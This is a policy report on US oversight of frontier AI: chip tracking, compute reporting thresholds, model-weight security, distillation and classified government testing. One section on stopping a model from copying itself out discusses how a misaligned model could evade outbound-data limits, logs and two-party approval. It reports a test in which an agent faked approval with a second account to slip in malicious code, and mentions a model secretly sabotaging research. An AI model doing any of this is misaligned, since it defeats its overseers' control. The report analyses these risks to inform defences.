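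On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software sends operating data to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement. American neoclouds are exempt, so Nvidia will have better information about some clusters in Malaysia than the US government has about clusters in Texas.

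### Checking what a chip computes

The signature that makes location checks trustworthy can also show that chips are genuine. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that smugglers can pass inspections by showing auditors non-functional replica servers. A replica has no valid key, so it cannot produce a valid signature. If 30,000 chips in a building each sign a different random number, an inspector knows that the building contains at least 30,000 genuine chips. Attestation can also confirm that nobody has altered a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, so an overseer can trust the firmware's other measurements.

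In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) uses this idea to design a system for verifying training runs, partly so that governments can enforce rules inside their own borders. Each chip's firmware occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory, and the developer keeps a log of how it trained each model. An inspector takes a random sample of chips, reads the fingerprints and asks the developer for the training logs that explain them. The inspector can check that the logs are genuine by repeating small parts of the training. Officials also monitor chip sales so that nobody can assemble a large cluster that inspectors don't know about.

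Inspectors would probably need to examine only a small sample of chips to detect a secret run. If a developer used 3% of its chips in one, an inspector who examined 100 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used. This assumes that the chips keep their fingerprints until the inspection and that the developer cannot choose which chips the inspector sees.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) favours a related approach based on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the chip's owner cannot tamper with. A developer could use it to prove how much computation a run took, or which dataset it used, without revealing sensitive data. CNAS also proposes operating licences for chips, which an authority could refuse to renew if, for example, the owner had acquired the chip illegally.

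*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) goes further and proposes putting a separate processor next to each AI chip to monitor it, with both sealed inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The extra processor could enforce rules as well as report on compliance, for instance by blocking a training run above an agreed size. Its software would be open and updatable, so governments could change the rules without replacing the chips.

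Existing prototypes are much less ambitious. Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated location checks on H100s using ordinary Google cloud servers, and Fleet Intelligence includes cryptographic attestation for Nvidia's two newest chip generations. Neither verifies a training run. Shavit's scheme would need new firmware, and Petrie and colleagues' scheme would need new hardware. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, so a requirement introduced in 2027 would affect few chips before 2029 and would not cover those already in data centres.

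### What a compute threshold would catch

Until such hardware exists, a domestic overseer would depend mainly on developers' reports and use the other records to check them. A common proposal is to require a report for any training run that uses more than 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at its 16-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,500 H100s.

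At $30,000 each, these chips cost almost $1 billion. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster needs about 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes use on average. A developer could hardly hide such a cluster from its chip supplier, its builders and its electricity company all at once, so an overseer could check whether the biggest developers were reporting their large training runs honestly.

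The threshold works less well for other ways of building and using a powerful model. A developer could distribute a run across ten sites with 3,250 chips each. A duty that applied to each data centre separately would not cover that run, but lawmakers can prevent this by counting all the compute that goes into one model. Distribution also makes training technically harder, because the sites have to exchange data over slower connections.

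Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, is harder to deal with. A company can download a public model and spend 10^25 operations making it better at hacking, a tenth of the threshold. If the rule also counted the compute used to train the original model, a student who spent an afternoon adapting the same model would have to file a report. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models take a middle course. A company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The hacking model would also fall below this limit if the original had taken 10^26 operations.

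Running a finished model, known as inference, does not count as training. After its 90-day run, the developer can use the same 32,500 chips for inference. If each copy of the model needs a server with eight chips, the company can run about 4,000 copies at once and use them for AI research. This may involve no sale, export or outside customer. The developer's training report could be accurate and still omit this internal deployment, where a misaligned system might first cause harm.

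Better algorithms weaken a fixed reporting threshold just as they weaken a fixed export limit. If the compute needed halves every year, then in three years about 4,100 H100s will be enough for the same 90-day run. The overseer could lower the threshold, but would then receive reports from many companies far behind the frontier. Training compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers to question first, but somebody still has to test what their models can do.

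### What existing law allows

BIS runs its chip controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. None of these occurs when Nvidia delivers chips to an American company in Texas. The Act also restricts some help that Americans give to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, but that restriction doesn't cover ordinary AI training in the United States.

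The Act does apply to one kind of domestic activity. If a company in San Francisco releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national who is not a permanent resident, the law treats the release as an export. BIS could in theory control some of the know-how behind frontier models and make developers apply for licences for their foreign staff. This would be a poor safety rule, because the need for a licence would depend on an engineer's immigration status, not on how the model behaves. A company could avoid it by assigning only citizens and permanent residents to the project. BIS has also moved towards looser control, removing an earlier restriction on model weights in its November 2026 rule, as Holland & Knight note.

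Pending legislation would do little to change this. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department authority over computing power that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Act would not give BIS any new authority over an American company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas.

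The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a better legal basis because it does not depend on anything crossing a border. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can meet the country's defence needs. President Biden used the Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 to require reports from AI developers, and in September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make these reports regular.

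Under the proposal, companies would have told BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months. They would also have reported computing clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits. BIS would then have asked how they protected the training process, who held the weights, and what they had found in red-team tests for dangerous behaviour. The executive order defined the relevant models to include those that could evade human control through deception, so the questions would have covered misalignment as well as misuse.

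President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never made the rule final. A later president could try again without waiting for Congress, but the legal basis has several weaknesses:

- Section 705 lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.
- The maximum fine that the section sets for wilfully ignoring a demand is $10,000, although it also allows up to a year in prison.
- Companies could argue in court that a power to study defence industries does not support permanent supervision of AI safety.
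- The government could collect information about a dangerous training run, but the survey power would not let it stop the run.

A new statute could remove these weaknesses by placing the reporting duty on whoever trains or operates a model, wherever the chips are. They would need to report before a large training run begins, and again on later training and internal deployment. Inspectors would need access to chip, energy and cloud records to check what developers told them. The statute would also need to let the agency revise the threshold, require it to protect trade secrets, and set penalties large enough to matter to a company that spends $1 billion on chips. Whether the agency should also be able to halt a run is a separate decision that belongs with the bills that would bind developers directly.

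### Privacy, security, sales and state power

Developers have good reason to protect information about their training runs, because a competitor who learned a run's size and timing could infer a lot about the next product. Signal-delay checks reveal almost none of this information, and trusted execution environments could limit what more detailed checks disclose. Sales and cloud records reveal more, so it matters who holds them. Nvidia is a poor choice to hold them in the United States, because several large American developers are designing chips to compete with its own.

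Security is a harder problem. When Chinese officials raised concerns about its chips in 2025, Nvidia replied that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to the Taipei Times (2025). Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that it involves neither backdoors nor kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* even claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. This is an overstatement, because Huizenga's text only rules out reading the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch. But the supporters are basically right about location checks, since a server can measure a delay without any control over the chip.

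The same answer does not work for operating licences, which exist to let someone stop a chip. Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make every advanced chip verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If every chip in the country needed such a licence, the signing keys that could stop a dangerous training run might also let a thief or a rogue official shut down AI systems in hospitals and banks. Designers could reduce this risk by requiring several independent parties to approve any change and by exempting small clusters, but they could not eliminate it without giving up the power to stop a chip.

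Industry executives also say that compulsory tracking would discourage exports and give Chinese competitors more of the world market, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds weakens this argument, though the company announced it just before its chief executive had to face Congress. The argument is weaker still for domestic oversight, because an American developer is unlikely to buy Huawei chips to avoid filing a report. The developer might move some training abroad, but a statute that covered it wherever it used chips would still apply.

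The most serious drawback is the concentration of power in the state. An agency that could switch off any cluster could use that power to punish a critic or, as Chan and colleagues fear, to protect a favoured company. Sastry and colleagues also list centralised power among the dangers of governing through compute. The danger is much smaller if the agency can only collect reports and inspect records, and must go to court before it stops anything. Going to court takes time, and a misaligned system might do serious damage in the meantime. Even so, reporting and inspection are the sensible place to start, because they require no new hardware and give officials much less power to abuse than a switch inside every chip would.

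## Securing model weights against theft

Reporting training runs does not prevent the resulting model weights from being stolen. A frontier model's weights take up a few terabytes, so a thief could carry them out on a pocket-sized drive. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a rival would need the data, the algorithms and the compute to build an equivalent model, and the compute reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4. With a stolen copy, it would need only the model's architecture, which it may be able to infer from the weights, and enough chips to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

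A developer can filter dangerous questions and answers, search logs for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but none of these safeguards affects a copy of the model running outside the developer's servers. Other safeguards are part of the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. A thief can reverse that training at a tiny fraction of the original cost by showing the model examples of compliance, and could then distribute the unrestricted version at scale, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. The thief can also train the model further, for example to make it better at hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

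### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software to bribing an engineer, tampering with a supplier's equipment, picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions and breaking in with guns. Attacks can also be cheap, since a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

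Each of RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) names the most capable attacker that a system should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs, reputable cloud providers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that makes copying difficult, monitoring of insiders |
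| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outbound data, encryption of weights in use, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret information |

A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer, so a strong defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a weak defence against another. RAND therefore wants two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The strength of the attackers at the highest level justifies the effort. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from an industry task force (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), compares them to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

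Limits on outbound data can protect the weights even after an attacker has broken in, because the weights are much larger than the text a model produces. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. Over a 10-gigabit connection, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, copying takes 23 days, but the server can send customers roughly 250,000 tokens a second. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would still need almost six days.

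Some of RAND's experts thought this measure would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The example supports the first view, but it describes a server that only sends text. A company that trains one model across several sites has to move far more data between them.

### How secure the frontier companies are

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a May talk on protecting data centres, that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while a few might be starting on SL4 and some were much further behind. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that assesses developers, judged that OpenAI's published measures sounded like SL2 or slightly better. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. These estimates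 are informal and companies keep their systems largely secret, so small differences between the estimates mean little.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the company's report, states that Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic expressly excluded sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown attack methods, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Its admission about its own protections is credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Its claim about competitors deserves less weight, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and the comparison makes its own position look better.

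A breach in April 2026 showed how an attacker can get in through a supplier. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept out of general release. Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks, although Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the models but did not get the weights.

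Better security may arrive too late. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. They mainly have in mind a company that is close to fully automating AI research. But in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI systems could fully automate the work of large research teams, including AI research teams, as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, the models most worth stealing will exist for at least a year before the security designed for them is ready.

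### Who has to protect the weights

No general U.S. law requires a developer to reach a particular security level. Existing rules and promises vary widely in how binding they are.

| Instrument | Force | What it means for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Export control on weights, ECCN 4E091 | Mandate, never enforced and now removed | Get a licence before sending certain weights abroad |
| NSPM-11, section 4(c) | Request | Accept government help, or decline it |
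| California's frontier AI law | Disclosure duty, with penalties | Publish a security policy and follow it |
| EU AI Act | Mandate | Provide "adequate" cybersecurity |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary commitment | Choose which attackers to withstand and take suitable measures |
| Defence contracts | Mandate for contractors | Protect the government's information to a set standard |
| Companies' own frameworks | Promise | Do what the company has said it will do |

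The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the export classification 4E091 for unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for close allies. A related rule covered weights that foreign companies had produced with controlled American chips. Neither control was enforced, and BIS formally removed both in November 2026, as Holland & Knight explain.

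Removing the export control on model weights has a limited effect on the risk of theft, because export licences cover only what a company deliberately sends abroad. The control could have kept weights out of badly protected foreign data centres, but it set no security standard for weights stored in California.

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, addresses theft. It gave the defence and energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with willing companies. Besides vetting staff and sharing intelligence, the partnerships may include joint exercises in which experts attack a company's systems, and research that companies cannot do alone. Companies need this kind of help most, because RAND expects SL5 to require assistance from the national security community.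 But the deadline binds only the agencies, and a company with poor security may decline to take part so that the government does not find out how poor it is.

A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company can comply while promising very little. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring adequate protection for models that carry systemic risk and for the buildings and equipment that hold them. The accompanying code of practice asks companies to plan for insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers they expect. A company that signs the code could therefore decide that it does not expect a state to attack and leave state attackers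 out of its plans.

Defence contracts set a clearer standard but have a narrower scope. Contractors that handle sensitive unclassified government information normally have to follow NIST SP 800-171, a set of federal security requirements that RAND also includes in SL3. These requirements apply to systems that hold the government's information, so they generally do not cover the copy of the weights that a developer uses to serve commercial customers. A thief needs only one copy and can steal whichever is least protected.

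Companies' own promises are mostly conditional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that will adopt measures based on RAND's report only if it sees evidence that its models have become proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The evaluation scored that developer 0% for setting measurable security thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4 as capabilities grow, but AI Lab Watch saw no reason to think the plans were credible. Anthropic aims to make "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, and says its goals may change.

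Some people want a firmer approach. IFP, a think tank, has published a proposal by researchers behind the RAND report for a national sprint towards SL5. The podcaster Rob Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to secure their weights against theft before they train more powerful models, a condition that none of the existing instruments sets.

### Distillation and stolen know-how

A rival can copy much of a model's skill without touching its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The rival only needs accounts with the developer and a large number of questions, and it can leave refusals out of the training data. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that six companies based in China had done this on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale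 AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the campaigns also tried to capture how the models reason.

Securing the weights does not stop distillation, which is training a new model on an existing model's answers, because a useful product has to send answers to its customers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks, but the defences against it apply to the service that customers use rather than to the weights. One defence is to limit how many questions each account may ask, which a rival can get around by opening more accounts.

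Anthropic has tried to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. It gives users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and a smaller model paraphrases the passages that the main model writes between uses of its tools. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, the transcripts improved coding and hacking skills clearly less than before, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them. It also expects that blocking distillation and other ways of extracting a model's abilities will make stealing the weights more attractive.

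Research methods are a separate target. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a person can pass on some of them in a brief conversation, and that no single file contains them all. A limit on outbound data that delays a two-terabyte transfer for weeks would not stop someone from sending a few lines of code. A rival with that code and enough chips may be able to train a comparable model.

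### Preventing a model from copying itself out

A limit on outbound data would also slow a misaligned model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside server. Sending two terabytes would take it 23 days, the same as a human thief. Access logs may also reveal the attempt, requiring two people to approve a release prevents a single compromised account from releasing the weights, and a list of permitted programs can block the code that the model would need.

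Like Shah and colleagues, Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as insiders. They say the defences against such models "substantially overlap" with those against hostile states, but their draft contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models. For now, most protection against these models comes from measures meant for spies. The EU code is an exception, because its measures for companies expressly include guarding against models that copy themselves out.

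A model also differs from a human spy in ways that weaken these controls. It already runs on the protected chips, and it may write code that staff then approve. It may also control several accounts at once, and two-party approval is useful only if the two parties are separate. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent used a second account to fake approval for a change that contained hidden malicious code.

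Logs help only if someone examines them. According to ai.rud.is, an automated monitor checked just 0.2% of some internal Anthropic traffic in which models use tools. Anthropic wants comprehensive records of its critical development work by January 2027, and plans to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". This could make the overlap between security and containment deliberate, although the company would depend on one AI system to monitor another.

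A misaligned model could cause harm without leaving the developer's systems. It could sabotage the developer's research, or run an unauthorised copy of itself on the developer's own chips, without sending any weights through the outbound limit. Thiergart argues that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that containment could provide time to find something better. On that view, weight security can delay one form of misaligned behaviour, but developers still need other methods to detect and correct the misalignment.

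### What remains uncovered

Weight security reduces misuse mainly by preventing criminals from obtaining and spreading an unrestricted model. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers SL3 appropriate for current models for this reason. Weight security does not prevent misuse by a paying customer who gets past the filters or an executive with authorised access.

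Securing weights against theft also does not limit what a developer does with its own model. A company could protect its weights at SL5 and still put the model in charge of important research without testing it properly. Theft prevention may ease the race between states a little, because a government that expects its lead to be stolen has more reason to hurry. But a rival that cannot steal the leading model may try to sabotage it instead. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply as both sides approach automated AI research.

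Once a developer publishes a model's weights, protecting them from theft achieves nothing. Ding and Anderson note in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that open models attract hackers. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Some Chinese developers have since become more cautious, and Alibaba did not publish the weights of its latest flagship model. A draft rule from China's Ministry of Commerce could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" models. China was considering this restriction at about the time the United States removed its own control on weights.

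### Slower research, less scrutiny and concentrated power

The SL5 draft would require systems with direct access to the weights to run on isolated networks, each inside a single facility. Large transfers between facilities would have to be carried on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

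Staffing is another difficulty. Some of RAND's experts said that access to the weights had to be cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart argues that American security clearances take too long for AI companies, and that many of the companies' technical staff are foreign citizens they could not replace. Strictly separating teams would also slow research by preventing colleagues from sharing what they learn.

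AI Lab Watch concludes that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would overtake it. This is a good reason to apply the same rule to every company, but it doesn't justify delaying cheaper measures, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights.

Tighter security also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company is doing. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls on its weights, but the public version omits the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. This is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it means readers cannot judge how strong the controls are. Under the SL5 draft, researchers who study a model's internal workings would have to do so inside the isolated network. Independent evaluators could work there after vetting, and Anthropic has committed to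 embedding some in the company. They would see much more than outsiders, but few other people could check their conclusions.

Restricting access to the weights gives more power to the people who keep it. If a few dozen people control the most capable model in the world, they or their superiors could use it without the filters that apply to customers. Requiring two approvals stops a rogue engineer, but may not stop two employees following the chief executive's orders. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic recommends protection against insiders, including the CEO. Government help creates a similar problem, because an agency that vets staff gains influence over who can use the model. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state, and warns that companies will have much more difficulty protecting weights from intelligence services that operate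 against domestic targets.

### Is China already stealing weights?

Wiblin says it "seems entirely possible" that the Chinese government can steal weights from American companies and is already doing so. The claim that it can steal them has good support. Anthropic admits that it cannot stop the most capable states, and outside estimates put other frontier companies at similar or lower levels of security. Experts disagree about whether better security would be enough. Some told RAND that SL3 measures could stop any attacker, while others told it that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

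The claim that theft is already happening has much less support. Wiblin gives no evidence for it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Weights have leaked before, including those of an early Meta model in 2023, but apparently because someone passed on a copy that Meta had shared. The lack of a known theft is only weak reassurance, because most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, according to RAND.

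The distillation campaigns are weak evidence against large-scale theft, because a company that already had Claude's weights would have little need to collect its answers. But a Chinese intelligence service might have stolen the weights without sharing them with commercial developers. Policymakers should therefore assume that a determined state could steal the weights of current models, but not that one already has. A successful theft would undo much of the delay that chip controls create, because the thief could skip the training run.

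## How the US government tests frontier models in classified settings

The harm a thief or a paying customer could do with a model depends on the model's capabilities. The US government tests those capabilities before release under two voluntary programmes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian body in the Commerce Department, runs the older one. Executive Order 14409 created the newer one in June 2026 and gave the programme's most important decision to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department.

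### Testing at CAISI

Companies that have agreements with CAISI can offer it their models for testing before public release. The agreements also cover tests after release and joint research. Anthropic and OpenAI signed such agreements in 2024, and CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

The model's developer often supplies a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals hide what a model can do. If a model refuses 90 of 100 hacking tasks and completes 8 of the other 10, it scores 8%. A criminal who got around the refusals might get it to complete about 80 of the 100.

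CAISI's staff specialise in measuring AI systems, but other agencies know more about weapons and hacking. Experts from those agencies can join the tests, and they give regular feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, which are premises and computer networks the government has approved for secret information. Testers there can ask a model about a real weapon or an unpublished software flaw without revealing either to people who lack clearance.

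The agreements provide for sharing information with the company, which then decides whether to improve the model. CAISI cannot delay a model's release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. This number shows that companies cooperate, but it does not measure how often a test led to changes in a model.

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If CAISI ran 20 evaluations a year and did nothing else, it could spend $500,000 on each. The White House removed one director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months.

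### The end of CAISI's public assessments

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. One report compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other language models. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, CAISI combined scores from nine widely used public benchmarks with an internal test called PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. The TRAINS Taskforce has not disclosed the benchmarks it uses.

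About a week after President Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who also said the White House had CAISI take down its announcement of the three new agreements. CAISI continued to test models internally. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House's science director about the reported halt (Budd, 2026).

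The halt was still in place in November, when the Associated Press reported that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The public can no longer read how particular models performed, but the halt did not apply to everything CAISI wrote. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take uninstructed actions, which CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in October.

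The DeepSeek report relied mostly on public tests, so it is hard to see how it endangered national security. A struggle over who controls testing at least partly explains the halt. Some officials saw it as Cairncross and his allies trying to gain more say, according to the Hindustan Times, and others complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, argued for preserving the center's power.

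By November, the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen, and interference would be hard to detect without published assessments.

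### A model's route under Executive Order 14409

Under section 3 of the White House order, a developer can first ask the government whether its model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials measure the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified benchmark and compare the result with a threshold. Several agencies share responsibility for designing the benchmark, but the NSA's director decides whether the model is covered after consulting Cairncross and other officials. The benchmark measures how well a model can hack, not how likely it is to do so. A model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

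If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. Early access is meant to let companies that run power grids, banks or hospitals use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get it.

The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site relaying an Axios report, described a May draft of the order under which companies would share models with the government at least 90 days before public release. The final order allows at most 30 days, counted back from the release to trusted partners instead of the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Government access could begin on 30 January, which is 30 days before the partners get the model and 91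 days before the public does. If the developer instead released the model to everyone on 1 March, government access could begin only 30 days before public release.

The order gives no reason for the change, but the administration was divided. The Machine Herald reported that disagreement between officials who wanted less regulation and those who were more worried about security had slowed the draft. White House advisers including David Sacks, a venture capitalist, warned that overzealous testing could delay releases, according to the Hindustan Times. The administration probably shortened the review to get the order signed, although no published account shows who proposed 30 days. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. The order also provides no new money for the review.

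Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for companies that develop, publish or distribute new models. A developer can therefore ignore the programme, or complete it and release the model even if the testers object. Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a bank that officials refused to accept as a trusted partner could not use the order to challenge that decision in court.

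But section 3(c) only governs how officials may interpret section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already had. On 12 June, ten days after the order, BIS gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit for information about the programme, points out that BIS relied on export-control authority it had never used in this way. Review under the order is legally voluntary, but developers deciding whether to take part know that the government has other powers it might use.

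### What the August framework contains

The order gave officials until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that they met the deadline, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

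Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on it. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either condition. "National security risks" could include biology, which would make the framework broader than the order's cyber benchmark, or it could refer only to hacking.

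During the review, the company must limit employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. These conditions would make the model harder to steal and would restrict internal deployment for up to 30 days. However, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. By then, staff may have used the model for months, and a misaligned model could already have done harm inside the company.

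The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release, which leaves a large gap in protection against misuse. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer defended the design in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. He is right that a voluntary American programme cannot make Chinese companies submit their models, but that does not justify exempting American companies that plan to publish their weights. CAISI can at least test open models without the developer's permission, as it did with DeepSeek's.

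| Item | Status | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Published | The full text |
| Benchmark and threshold | Classified | That they concern cyber capability |
| August framework | Unclassified but withheld | An outline from people briefed on it |
| Trusted partners | Undisclosed | Neither their names nor the criteria for choosing them |
| CAISI's assessments of models | Publication halted in June 2026 | Earlier reports |

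The White House has no plans to publish the framework. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release in a letter they shared with Semafor. Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, and the government soon released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of interest blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but around the start of November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

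It is also unclear which models have been through the framework. Protect Democracy told the court in September that new models were going through the review, but it was suing partly to learn which companies were taking part. The publicly known reviews took place before officials had finished the August framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Anthropic's two suspended models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google said it had given the government before release. These cases show that the leading developers give the government early access, but not how the framework works.

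### What classification makes possible

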